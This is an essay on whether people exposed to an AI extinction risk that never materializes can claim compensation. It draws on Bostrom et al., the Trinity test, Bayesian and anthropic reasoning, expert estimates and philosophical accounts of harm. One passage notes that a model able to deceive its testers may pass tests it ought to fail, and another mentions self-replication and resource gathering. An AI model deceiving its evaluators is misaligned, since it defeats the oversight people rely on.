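# Who can claim compensation for an AI extinction risk that never materializes

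## The claim, the possible claimants and the two outcomes

Whether anyone can claim compensation for an extinction risk that never materializes is a question in moral philosophy, with a counterpart in tort law (the law under which people sue one another for injury and loss). The people who build very powerful artificial intelligence (AI) may expose everyone alive to some chance of extinction without asking them. If extinction happens, nobody remains to claim compensation, and the people who would have been born later never exist. If it does not happen, the survivors' only basis for a claim is that they were exposed to the risk, and it is far from obvious that exposure alone entitles anybody to payment.

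### The argument from exposure

The discussion starts with an argument by Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2018). They define superintelligence as general AI that greatly outstrips human cognitive capacities. They assume, without trying to prove it, that superintelligence will arrive this century, and also assume that it would bring substantial risks, even existential ones. Readers who reject this assumption are invited to treat the rest as an intellectual exercise. Given the assumption, the three think it plausible that the chance of AI-induced destruction, including human extinction, would not be very small.

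Everyone would bear this risk, whether or not they took part in the project or consented to it. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence but would still share the danger. They argue that fairness norms therefore require that she also get a commensurate portion of the benefits if things turn out well. Economists call a cost that an activity imposes on people outside it an externality. Bostrom and colleagues use the term "risk externality" because the girl bears a chance of a cost.

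The argument depends on the step from "she bears the risk" to "she should share the gain", which Bostrom and colleagues do not defend from the ground up. They aim to be somewhat neutral between moral and political outlooks, so they ask only in which direction the special circumstances of superintelligence should push policymakers, whatever their starting views. They conclude that, to the extent that an actor cares about fairness, that actor should want the development of AI to bring a reasonable degree of compensation or benefit-sharing to everybody it exposes to risk. This conclusion does not apply to an actor who gives fairness no weight. Even for an actor who does care, compensation is only a feature of good policy, and a policy can be good without the girl having any right to demand it. Anyone who wants to turn the argument into a claim against a particular debtor has to show that she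 has such a right and that the debtor owes her.

Bostrom and colleagues generalize the point into their Risk Compensation Principle. Under it, policymakers who aim at the public good should consider arranging compensation for the "probabilistic harm" that people incur when someone else's activity puts them at risk. They say the case for this is strongest where full compensation after the event is impossible, because the victim is dead or the perpetrator lacks the money or insurance, or where it would not be paid for some other reason.

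The usual practice is to require compensation only after harm occurs. A factory that might poison a river pays the fishermen only if it does, and the prospect of paying gives its owners a reason to be careful. This approach fails when the harm destroys the means of paying for it. Extinction is the extreme case, since it kills every victim, every heir and the debtor as well. An AI developer would pay nothing if everyone died, because nobody would be left to pay, and nothing if humanity survived, because nobody would have died. Some have therefore looked to payment in advance.

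Bostrom and colleagues warn against applying the principle in a way that unduly inhibits socially desirable risk-taking, such as experiment and innovation. They worry about incentives, because a rule that charges an innovator for the risks she imposes on outsiders but gives her no credit for the benefits she brings them could be worse than a rule that ignores both. AI developers could rely heavily on this argument, since they expect their products to advance medicine.

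Bostrom and colleagues are imprecise about who should receive something. In one place they name a set that includes "at least" all humans alive when the dangerous transition occurs. In another, setting out a goal they call universal benefit, they name everybody alive at the transition "or who could be negatively affected by it". Neither description makes clear whether a child born ten years after a safe transition is included. She was not alive when it happened, and whether it could have affected her negatively depends on how one treats a person whom the bad outcome would have prevented from existing, a question on which they take no position.

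Two of their other arguments also support giving everyone money, and are easy to confuse with the argument about the girl. The first is that nobody knows yet who will build superintelligence or where, and most people value an extra dollar less the richer they are, so nearly everyone has reason to want an insurance-like scheme that spreads the winnings. The second is based on abundance. An income of $40,000 a year for each of 7.6 billion people costs about $300 trillion. For that to be 5% of world output, output would have to reach about $6 quadrillion, which is 50 to 75 times its 2017 level (the range reflects two ways of comparing prices across countries), or roughly six doublings. At that point, refusing would be very hard to excuse. But both arguments would hold just as well if superintelligence were perfectly safe, so someone can accept them without agreeing that people should be paid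 for risk.

### Two outcomes and three groups

The *danger period* is the time during which AI could have caused extinction. *Exposed people* are everyone alive at any point in it, including a baby born in its last week and a man who dies of a stroke halfway through. *Later-born people* come into existence after the danger period has ended safely. *Never-existing people* are those who would have been born if humanity had not gone extinct. Combining these three groups with the two outcomes gives six cases.

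| | Extinction | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed people | They die and lose the rest of their lives. Nobody remains to claim, or to pay. | They ran a risk of death that came to nothing. Those still living can claim. |
| Later-born people | Empty. Nobody is born after extinction. | They are alive and can claim. They were not yet born while the danger lasted, and extinction did not happen. |
| Never-existing people | They never get the lives they would have had. There is nobody to claim. | Empty. No extinction has kept anyone from being born. |

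The worst losses all occur if humanity goes extinct. About eight billion people die, and the lives that never begin may be far more numerous. In a footnote that relies on optimistic guesses about settling other stars, Bostrom and colleagues estimate that the reachable universe could support around 10<sup>35</sup> biological human lives. One may doubt that figure, and doubt more seriously whether a life that never begins is a loss to anybody. Whether or not those doubts are justified, extinction leaves no claimants and no court, unlike an ordinary fatal accident, after which a widow, a child or an estate can bring the case.

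If humanity survives, there are billions of possible claimants, but none of them has lost anything to extinction. Some will have lost jobs or sleep to AI, but a lost job is a separate loss, which a person can complain of whether or not AI ever threatened to kill her. So no cell of the table contains both a person able to claim and an actual loss from extinction, and ordinary compensation requires both.

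The grid simplifies in two ways. A catastrophe that killed half of humanity would fit neither column. Many survivors would have realized losses, and their claims would be of a familiar kind, however hard to collect. Also, later-born and never-existing people are to a large extent the same possible people under different outcomes. Suppose the girl in Azerbaijan would have a granddaughter in 2080 if all went well. That granddaughter is a later-born person if humanity survives and a never-existing one if it goes extinct. Because she would exist only in the safe outcome, her case is close to what philosophers call the non-identity problem, the difficulty that a choice cannot make people worse off if they would never have existed without it.

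### Terms

Someone *imposes a risk* when their actions create or raise the chance that someone else suffers something bad. A driver who takes a residential street at twice the speed limit imposes a risk on the children playing there. If she hits nobody, the risk is *unrealized*, but she still imposed it.

A *harm* is a setback to someone's interests, usually judged against how she would otherwise have fared. A cyclist who breaks her wrist in a pothole is worse off than she would have been on a mended road. A *wrong* is a breach of something owed to a particular person, and it need not set her back. A lodger who secretly reads his landlady's diary and never mentions it has wronged her, though her life may go exactly as it would have otherwise.

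*Compensation* is a payment or benefit owed to a person to make up for a loss or a wrong. A dry cleaner who ruins a coat and pays for a new one is compensating its owner. A neighbour who gives someone a spare coat on a cold day may give something of the same value, but this is kindness rather than compensation because he didn't owe them the coat.

To judge an act *ex ante* is to judge it before the outcome is known, and to judge it *ex post* is to judge it afterwards. A family that insures its house against fire has chosen sensibly ex ante, even if the house never burns. A drunk driver who gets home without incident acted badly ex ante, although ex post he harmed no one. Everyone exposed to an extinction risk stands to lose everything ex ante, but if the risk never materializes, they have lost nothing ex post. The Risk Compensation Principle takes the ex ante view, and its phrase "probabilistic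 harm" treats the chance of a loss as though it were already a harm. Many philosophers and most defendants would want an argument for treating it that way.

### Who admits the risk, and who pays for it

Several of the developers concede that the risk exists. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which calls for making the reduction of that risk a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since told prospective shareholders that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A claimant would quote that statement, although companies going public habitually list every danger they can think of, as a finance professor pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages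 of risks*. The list partly serves to protect the company from its own investors.

Governments differ in how worried they are about AI extinction. When asked about human extinction on the radio, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he was "incredibly worried", according to LBC's *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction*. *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026) reported that President Trump said in September that he had no concerns about AI extinction. A defendant might one day cite his statement against a claimant in the United States.

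As of December 2026, no government or developer appears to pay anyone for exposure to this risk, and no well-advanced proposal would change that. Six technology companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, committing to internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. None of these measures involves paying the public, and Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the accord is voluntary and not legally enforceable. Congress had passed no federal AI law by mid-October. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes a bill Anthropic was then circulating to prevent harm by letting the government block certain dangerous models.

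The Trump administration prefers to rely on existing liability law, which does little for someone who was exposed to a risk but not harmed. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found few precedents for deciding who must pay even when there are clear victims, and someone who was only in danger is not a clear victim. A House Democrat's draft, covered in Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, would make it easier to sue developers, but its stated beneficiaries are people whom AI has harmed.

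Some schemes would pay people for reasons other than extinction risk. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares, subject to stockholder approval, to a fund that might make "direct distributions to specific populations", and gives disruption to workers as an example. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 50% public stake in the largest American AI companies, arguing that the public should share the profits. McNeal (2026), in *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*, put the resulting fund at about $7 trillion, from which a 5% yearly dividend would give everyone in the United States about $1,000. Malaysia's prime minister likes the idea and has asked two ministries to study a fund for Malaysians, as Lowyat.NET reported in *PM: Govt Exploring AI Wealth Fund For Malaysians*. Payments from any of these might feel like compensation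 to the people who received them, but they would be made because AI makes money. The American and Malaysian plans would also pay only their own populations, so the girl in Azerbaijan would get nothing from either, though she bears the same risk as a Californian.

### What a judge has to decide

Suppose the danger period has ended safely and someone makes a legal or moral claim for compensation against a developer. If there was never any risk, the claim fails. If there was a risk but exposure to it harmed nobody, the claim may still be valid, because the developer may have wronged people without harming them.

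1. Was there a risk at all, and how could anyone show it when nothing happened?
2. Is exposure that comes to nothing a harm to the people who lived through it?
3. Can exposure wrong someone whom it does not harm, and what does the developer then owe her?
4. What have courts done when people sued over exposure alone?
5. When must the developer pay, if extinction would leave no one to collect?
6. Could people who never exist have a complaint?
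7. Were people born after the danger period exposed to the danger in any sense that counts?
8. How much would the developer owe, and do the benefits of AI cancel the debt?

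## How to show there was a risk when nothing happened

A claimant first has to show that the developer put her at risk. The developer can raise the objection from hindsight, which is that humanity survived, so the AI may have been safe all along. If it was, it endangered nobody, however much it frightened people at the time.

The objection applies only when nothing visibly went wrong, which is the situation a claimant is most likely to face if all goes well. Suppose instead that an AI system had started to take over power stations and a chance hardware fault had stopped it. Everyone would have survived, but nobody could call the system safe.

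### Chance and evidence

In *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, Rowe describes a would-be killer, Beth, who aims a six-shooter at Adam while he sits on a park bench, unaware of her. She has loaded one round, so she reasonably believes that pulling the trigger has a one-in-six chance of killing him. But she doesn't know that the round is a blank, so she could not shoot him with that gun.

If risk means *chance*, a feature of the world that doesn't depend on what anyone believes, Adam was at no risk. If it means *evidential probability*, how likely something is given the available evidence, he faced a one-in-six risk of death. A developer whose system turns out to be harmless resembles Beth. Training fixes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, and those weights may already settle whether it would ever turn against people, though nobody can yet tell by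 examining them.

A claimant could argue that the chance of extinction was real by appealing to objective probability. In *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, Stefánsson defines this as the degree of belief of an ideal reasoner who knows as much about the relevant facts as it is possible to know. On this view, a woman with a hidden heart condition is at risk even if neither she nor anyone else ever finds out. But Stefánsson accepts that if a perfect predictor can foresee with certainty that a gun wired to a lottery machine will not fire, the probability that it fires is zero, and the man in front of it runs no objective risk. By the same reasoning, an AI developer would defeat the claim whenever an ideal reasoner could have worked out that the system was harmless. In a fully predictable world, drunk drivers who got home without hitting anyone would also have put no one at objective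 risk.

Another common account treats chance as frequency, so it yields a number only after someone picks a class of similar cases. Kenneth Simons, reviewing the philosopher John Oberdiek's book *Imposing Risk* for the online law journal Jotwell, gives the example of a man who has one probability of dying in a car crash as an American male and perhaps quite another as an actor born in Indiana. With AI, the estimate depends almost entirely on which class is chosen. A new model looks safe when grouped with past software releases, none of which has wiped out humanity, but much less safe when grouped with past encounters between a species and something more intelligent.

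A claim of wrongdoing must be based on evidential probability, because people can only make choices using the evidence they have or could get. If it were based on objective chance, two developers with the same evidence and the same precautions could differ in guilt because of a fact that neither could check. Rowe denies that risks are harms, but still holds that Beth wrongs Adam whether or not there was any objective chance of his being shot. He adds that people usually cannot know the objective risk they impose, so a rule based on it would give them little guidance.

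The moral philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson disagreed about the standard, holding that a person's duty depends on the actual facts. A developer could use this view to admit recklessness but deny that it breached any duty to the girl in Azerbaijan, since its system could not have hurt her. The position is coherent, but it also implies that Beth breached no duty to Adam when she pulled the trigger, which most people will find hard to accept.

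Oberdiek bases evidential probability on what a reasonable person would have concluded after taking reasonable care to investigate. If it depended on the developer's own beliefs, a careless optimist would never impose a risk. Under Oberdiek's standard, a company that skipped the obvious tests could not defend itself by saying it had seen no sign of danger. Rahul Kumar also treats risk as relative to evidence, which will matter for people born after the danger.

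### The Trinity test

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, set off its first device in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, in the Trinity test. Three years earlier the physicist Edward Teller had suggested to colleagues in Berkeley that the heat of such a bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, which would release more heat and could spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, consulted Arthur Compton, the head of the project's Chicago laboratory. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) recounts from Compton's memoir that the two men concluded they would need further experiments to confirm that the air was safe.

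Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, calculated that igniting the atmosphere was extremely unlikely. In a 1991 interview, he recalled being completely certain before the test that it would not happen (Horgan 2023, *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*). But Wiescher and Langanke point out that nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists could not rule ignition out in 1945.

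The best-known calculation dates from 1946, the year after the test. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin compared how fast fusion would release energy in very hot air with how fast the air would radiate it away. A fire can spread only if the release exceeds the loss. Even with deliberately pessimistic assumptions about how easily the nuclei would react, they found that the loss exceeded the release at every temperature. The ratio of loss to release, which they called the safety factor, was about 1.6 at its lowest, according to a comment by the historian Alex Wellerstein that Horgan reproduces. The air would reach that point only at tens of billions of degrees Fahrenheit, far hotter than any bomb they had in mind would make it. Bethe (1946) offered the public a simpler comparison. A bomb heats the surrounding air to about a million degrees, while the centres of ordinary stars are at about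 20 million, and even there the most likely reactions are at least 100 trillion times too slow for an explosion.

Teller and his co-authors nonetheless ended by asking for further work, because their argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental foundations. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, emphasizes this request, though he treats the report as if it came before the test. The order matters less than it might, since physicists who still wanted the measurements in 1946 did not have them at the time of the test in 1945. Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to make the measurements in the early 1950s, and they showed that fusion was even less likely than the report had assumed. When scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory repeated the analysis in the 1970s, they found that a runaway reaction would need an unimaginably large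 bomb and about 20 times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as the oceans contain.

The probability figures have a much weaker basis. They go back to a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had talked to Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a version in which Compton would have stopped the project if the odds of disaster were worse than about three in a million, and the calculated odds came out slightly lower. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* also presents three in a million as the limit for going ahead. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, and the historian James Hershberg, in Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Enormous Uncertainties*, as three in ten million, both roughly a tenth of Buck's. Bethe wrote in the 1970s that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities" but impossible.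 The 1946 report partly supports him, since a safety factor is a ratio of energies, not a probability.

Whether the Manhattan Project physicists imposed a risk on the world depends on what "risk" means. If it means objective chance, they imposed none, because the air could not have caught fire. If it means evidential probability, they imposed a small one, and its size depends on whose evidence one uses. Bethe had calculated whether the air could ignite. By his account, Compton had not seen the calculation and was still worried in 1959. The physicist Emilio Segrè recalled being terrified that the test would set the atmosphere alight. It seems fair to credit the project with what its own theorists knew, as one would credit a company with what its engineers knew. On that evidence, the remaining possibility was that the theory or the arithmetic was wrong.

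A three-in-a-million chance of killing all of the roughly 2.4 billion people alive in 1945 amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. Häggström does the same calculation for AI and gets 8,000 expected deaths from a one-in-a-million risk, though he warns that decision theorists disagree about multiplying very small probabilities by very large losses. Compton accepted some risk because he feared a German bomb, but Germany had surrendered two months before the Trinity test.

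Bethe could point to a well-tested theory and an enormous margin when he replied that talk of probabilities was a mistake. An AI developer might say the same, on the grounds that its system was never going to kill anyone, but it would have no comparable calculation to support the claim. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) observe in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that no one can say with any certainty how a model would act in situations unlike its training. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it judged in its technical report that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources, and added that the question needed further research. That was a sensible judgement about GPT-4, but it did not rule out the danger.

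### What survival proves

A developer can still argue that the danger was probably smaller than people feared, because otherwise humanity would probably be dead. The argument is sound, but survival is usually only weak evidence that the danger was small.

Suppose that before the danger period the evidence left two possibilities equally likely. Either systems built in this way, with these precautions, kill everyone 20% of the time, or they do so 1% of the time. The average estimate is 10.5%. Then humanity survives. Survival had an 80% chance under the first hypothesis and a 99% chance under the second. Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives the first hypothesis a new probability of

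(0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 0.40 / 0.895, or about 45%.

Surviving the danger lowers the average estimate by about one percentage point, to 0.45 × 20% + 0.55 × 1%, or about 9.5%.

Survival is much stronger evidence against extreme predictions. If the two hypotheses had been risks of 99% and 1%, survival would cut the probability of the first from 50% to 1%, and the average risk estimate from 50% to about 2%. After a safe transition, someone who had said that building superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone would have to admit that this was probably wrong, but someone who had said the risk was 20% would not.

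Some writers doubt that survivors can use their survival as evidence at all. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, a paper on events that could destroy the Earth or even the universe, starts from the fact that no observer can find that her own species has already died out. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) models this observation selection effect. In the model, a catastrophe happens with probability *P*, and humans survive it with probability *Q*. Among the histories that still contain people, the share with a past catastrophe is *PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*). If *P* is one half and *Q* is one tenth, that share is one in eleven, so people who took it as the probability of a catastrophe would badly underestimate the true probability of one half. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, named the effect and argued that it leads people to underestimate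 how often asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions and similar disasters occur when they are severe enough to leave no observers.

This reasoning helps the claimant in the AI case. If survivors were bound to find that they had survived, that finding doesn't favor a 1% risk over a 20% risk. The two hypotheses stay equally likely, and the average risk stays at 10.5%.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, denies that the historical record is biased in this way, and EA Forum's *Anthropic shadow* lists a 2022 post on the same side. A familiar thought experiment shows why one might agree. A prisoner faces a large firing squad, hears the shots and finds himself alive. He could not have found himself dead, but he should still suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. People exposed to a risk are in his position. They exist before the danger, can say in advance how likely survival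 is on each hypothesis, and then learn that they survived, so it seems right that they should update on their survival. The worry about bias is stronger for disasters in the remote past, before there was anyone to make a forecast.

In the example, the dispute is over one percentage point. It becomes large only if people took near-certain extinction seriously beforehand, because then updating moves the average from 50% to 2%, while without updating it stays at 50%.

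The developer went ahead when the evidence put the risk at 10.5%. Humanity's survival since then may lead a judge to lower that figure to 9.5%, which is a better estimate of how dangerous such systems are, but the developer did not have that evidence when it acted. If it did wrong, the wrong lay in going ahead given the earlier figure.

### Whose estimate counts

Nobody has a calculation that yields the 10.5%, so a judge would have to rely on published estimates. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025, letting them read each other's reasons and revise their answers. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want an international halt to the development of superintelligence, collect figures from several sources. The estimates concern different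 events.

| Source | Who made the estimate | Event | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | 272 experts, late 2025 | Catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities within five years, with no new safeguards | 21.5% |
| Saeri and colleagues | Forecasters in an earlier tournament | Human extinction from AI this century | About 3% |
| Scher and colleagues | "Many" experts, as of 2025 | Human extinction from future AI advances | Around 10% |
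| Scher and colleagues | Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilization | 10–25% |
| Scher and colleagues | AI researchers, 2023 survey | An "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, if AI outperforms humans at all tasks | 38% of them said at least 10% |
| Häggström | Himself, August 2025 | Existential catastrophe from AI | Double digits |

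The 21.5% figure is the easiest to misuse. Saeri and colleagues count more than a million deaths as a catastrophe, but they also count financial losses above $100 billion, which are far from extinction. Their 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4% shows how precisely the survey estimates the panel's average, and individual experts can differ by far more. They also caution that the numbers summarize belief and are not calibrated frequencies.

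The developer's own estimate is the obvious place to start. If the head of a company has put the risk at 10–25%, the company can hardly argue that no reasonable person saw a danger. But a low estimate should not clear the company, and a rule that relied only on developers' estimates would encourage them to stop giving any. Independent experts and forecasters provide a check on those estimates, although they have not seen the company's internal tests. They can also be wrong, and *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* points out that even when experts state an exact probability, the rest of us may still be in a state of uncertainty because we have to decide how far to trust them.

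Oberdiek would settle disagreements in the potential victim's favour by giving a risk its "gravest characterization". Simons doubts that this is clear enough to apply. A West Virginia coal miner faces a graver risk than his neighbours, and the risk is graver still if he is described as inattentive or as having bad lungs, so it is unclear how specific the description should be. For AI, Oberdiek's rule might mean adopting the highest estimate any expert gives. Häggström's proposal, that developers must show the risk is small before they release a system, is easier to use. If a developer has not done this, a judge could treat the range of informed outside estimates as the evidence the developer should have acted on.

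The forecasters' 3% is enough for a claimant to show that there was a risk, since it is 10,000 times Compton's supposed limit. But the difference between 3% and 25% matters a great deal once someone has to turn the probability into money.

A claim against one company is harder still, because these estimates are for AI in general and the company could say that its own share of the risk was small. Häggström shows how small risks add up. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% risk of extinction for the sake of what AI could do. If every new model from every company carried that risk, humanity would probably be extinct after 35 releases.

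### When the danger is over

Until the danger ends, exposed people can ask a developer to stop or to take more care, but they cannot yet say that the risk came to nothing. The danger that the Trinity test would ignite the atmosphere ended within moments. The fear that some bomb might do so lasted longer, because later bombs were bigger. Bethe wrote in 1946 that any improved bomb would need its own detailed examination before a test, and in 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, Teller asked another group to redo the calculation. In 1961, the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, the largest ever, without igniting the atmosphere. The measurements and the theory gave better grounds for confidence than any single harmless test, since they also applied to bombs that nobody had yet built.

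An AI system can remain dangerous long after its release. Häggström notes that the most advanced models tend to reveal undiscovered capabilities for many months after release, and that a model able to deceive its testers may pass tests it ought to fail. A year without disaster is therefore only weak evidence that the risk was low. Suppose the 20% and 1% risks from the earlier example were spread evenly over twenty years. One year without disaster would lower the probability that the risk was 20% from 50% to about 49.8%.

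The danger from a particular system ends if its owners delete every copy they have and it has not left one elsewhere. Otherwise, people have to learn enough about such systems to be confident that they are safe. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement, quoted by Scher and colleagues, calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and controllably. A similar consensus about systems already running would be a reasonable sign that the danger period had ended. Developers would have reasons both for and against announcing it, since the news would reassure their customers but also allow claims to begin.

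For some people the danger ends earlier. A man who dies of a stroke halfway through the danger period can no longer be killed by AI, so his heirs could say that the risk to him never materialized, even though the outcome for everyone else was still unknown.

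## Whether exposure that comes to nothing is a harm

A claimant who has shown that a developer endangered her still has to say what she lost. Many people believe that a wrongdoer owes compensation only to those it harmed. Rowe points out that far more acts call for compensation if a risk of harm is itself a harm. With AI, billions of survivors would have a claim of this kind if it is, and only some of them would if it is not.

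The hardest case is a *pure* risk, one that never materializes and that the person exposed to it never learns about. The girl in Azerbaijan bears a pure risk if humanity survives. She goes to school, falls in love and quarrels with her sister exactly as she would have in a world without dangerous AI. She feels no fear, so the only harm she could have suffered is the exposure itself.

Most writers on this question use the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg's idea of harm as a setback to interests. For him, a person has an interest in whatever she has a stake in. Basic interests, such as health and freedom from coercion, matter to people whatever they want from life, while others, such as winning a title, depend on a person's particular plans. Anyone who thinks the risk harmed the girl has to name a basic interest and show how the risk set it back.

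### An interest in not bearing risk

The most direct argument that exposure is itself a harm comes from the legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein. She argued in 2003 that people have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks, so imposing such a risk on them lowers their welfare. In her example, a man takes passengers up in a plane whose engine he has neglected to repair. Finkelstein thinks each passenger is harmed during the flight, even if the plane lands safely. She assumes that a person's life goes worse when the world is not as they want it, and that, other things being equal, people want to avoid any chance of something bad.

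The girl has no views on AI, but she presumably wants not to be in mortal danger from any cause. On Finkelstein's premises, she has therefore been harmed without noticing, much as a man whose friends mock him behind his back unknowingly lacks something he wants.

Critics have asked which wants should count. If a person's actual wants count, the faulty engine doesn't harm a thrill-seeker who likes the risk, or a baby who has never thought about engines. If what counts is what she would want with full knowledge, the engine doesn't harm her either, because she would know that the plane will land safely. Bowen (2022), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, thinks Finkelstein can avoid both problems by counting what a person would want if she knew everything about her situation except how it will turn out. For example, a girl who knew that a foreign company was running a one-in-ten risk of killing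 her would want it to stop.

Bowen rejects the argument for a different reason. He borrows the case of Dan, who wants snow in the mountains only so that he can ski. It snows, but Dan never goes skiing, so getting the snow he wanted does him no good. Bowen thinks people want to avoid risk in the same way, as a means of avoiding harm. The girl wants to avoid the risk of dying because she wants to live, and she does live.

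Bowen allows that risk might harm people who want safety for its own sake. But then the same developer, running the same risk, would have harmed one sister and not the other, just because the two wanted different things. Finkelstein also has to explain why the drivers who pass the girl on the road don't each harm her a little. She could say that only serious risks count, and a 3% chance of extinction would surely be serious enough, but that would not answer the point about Dan.

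### Options that are no longer safe

Oberdiek thinks a risk that hurts nobody can still be a harm because it takes away safe options. He starts from the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that people lead autonomous lives only if they have an adequate range of acceptable options. A trap hidden on a footpath, for example, makes the path unsafe, so a walker has fewer acceptable options even if she never goes that way or hears about the trap.

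Extinction risk fits this picture badly. A trap makes one path worse than the others, but none of the girl's options was safer than another, since a catastrophe would have reached her in her village, in Baku or in Buenos Aires. Oberdiek could answer that this made her position even worse, because she had no safe option. Yet she took the options she wanted, and they turned out as she had hoped.

Bowen describes a woman whose housemate plays Russian roulette with her while she sleeps. The gun doesn't fire. It is hard to name an option that she lost during the night. She could have lost every future choice, but Bowen argues that being at risk of losing one's choices is not the same as losing them. The same goes for the girl.

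Oberdiek's account also leaves out people who cannot plan a life, such as newborns and people in the last stages of dementia. Exposure would not harm them in this way, even though the developer put them in the same danger as everyone else.

Rowe also finds this view hard to combine with Oberdiek's idea of risk, which depends on the evidence a reasonable person would have. A trap is actually on the path, but Rowe argues that a risk in Oberdiek's sense exists only in the mind of the person who imposes it, and a belief can't close a path. One might reply that evidence also exists in test results and company files. But if the AI was harmless all along and the girl never saw that evidence, neither the AI nor the evidence affected her options.

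Bowen also discusses the philosopher Seth Lazar's related view that people harm others by avoidably making them depend on luck to escape wrongful harm. Part of Lazar's reason is that someone who depends on luck has less control over her life. The girl's survival did depend on events she couldn't influence. But she never had any control over asteroids or other countries' nuclear weapons, so AI can have taken away very little of her control.

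### The insult of being a target

Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, doubts that lost options are what matters. A woman who has survived a murder attempt mainly resents that somebody tried to kill her, not that one step to the left would have killed her. The attacker treated her as someone who doesn't matter, and Placani thinks this sets back her interest in dignity, which is basic to any life. People in comas have this interest too, so Placani can count them as victims, while Oberdiek has to leave them out.

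Placani's argument covers only people who raise the chance of harm, without the victim's consent, in order to bring the harm about. Most AI developers do not do this. She contrasts such people with Martin, who puts obstacles on a drag-racing course to make the race more exciting and would be devastated if anyone got hurt. A developer is even further from the cases she defends, because Martin wants the race to be dangerous and a developer would much prefer its system to be safe. As her argument stands, the girl has suffered no harm.

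A claimant could try to extend the argument, since Placani accepts that reckless and negligent risks can also damage dignity, though she does not try to say which ones do. A company that goes ahead without asking anybody, when its own chief executive puts the chance of catastrophe at 10–25%, might seem to be treating other people's lives as its own to risk, which is a kind of insult even if nobody meant it as one.

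Bowen objects that this gets the order of explanation backwards. Exposing someone to danger is disrespectful because one has a duty to her not to do it, so the disrespect can't explain the duty. He also notes the odd result that a justified risk would be harmless and an unjustified one harmful, because people who act with good reason do not insult those they endanger. Ordinary injuries are harms even when they are justified, as when a woman breaks a mugger's arm in self-defence. On the extended argument, a judge would have to decide whether the developer was justified before deciding whether it had harmed the girl.

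Rowe returns to Beth, who fires at Adam without realizing that her only round is a blank. She has insulted him as badly as if the round had been live, but there was no chance that she would shoot him. The insult therefore lies in what she did, and the risk adds nothing to it. This need not defeat a claim for compensation, because it doesn't matter to the claimant whether the risk or the contempt harmed her, provided that contempt she never notices is a harm at all.

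### Why risk alone may be no harm

In *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, Perry (2003) accepts that every harm sets back an interest but denies that every such setback is a harm. He thinks that people have core interests, such as life, health, freedom from pain, dignity and property, and that their other interests derive from these. For example, a cyclist's core interest in not breaking her leg gives her a derived interest in other people neither trying to break it nor doing things that might break it. Perry's strong intuition is that someone who acts against only a derived interest does no harm.

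Perry supports the intuition by pointing out that one can go on deriving interests indefinitely. The cyclist has an interest in drivers not drinking, in their friends not buying them drinks, and perhaps in the bar not opening near her route. The longer the chain, the less plausible it is to call a setback at the end of it a harm, so the line has to come somewhere. Perry tentatively draws it right after the core interests. He thinks people mind about risk because protecting the derived interests usually helps to protect the core ones. He thinks this can even justify a right against being put at risk, so that someone could breach the girl's rights without harming her.

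Placani accuses Perry of assuming his conclusion, because he starts by supposing that the risk sets back no core interest. But Perry supposes this only to isolate the question. He says that a risk may cause severe fright or subject someone to indignity, and he counts those as setbacks to core interests. The two disagree less than she suggests. Both could say that an attempted murder harms its target by degrading her, and Perry would add only that the probability of her death isn't what harms her.

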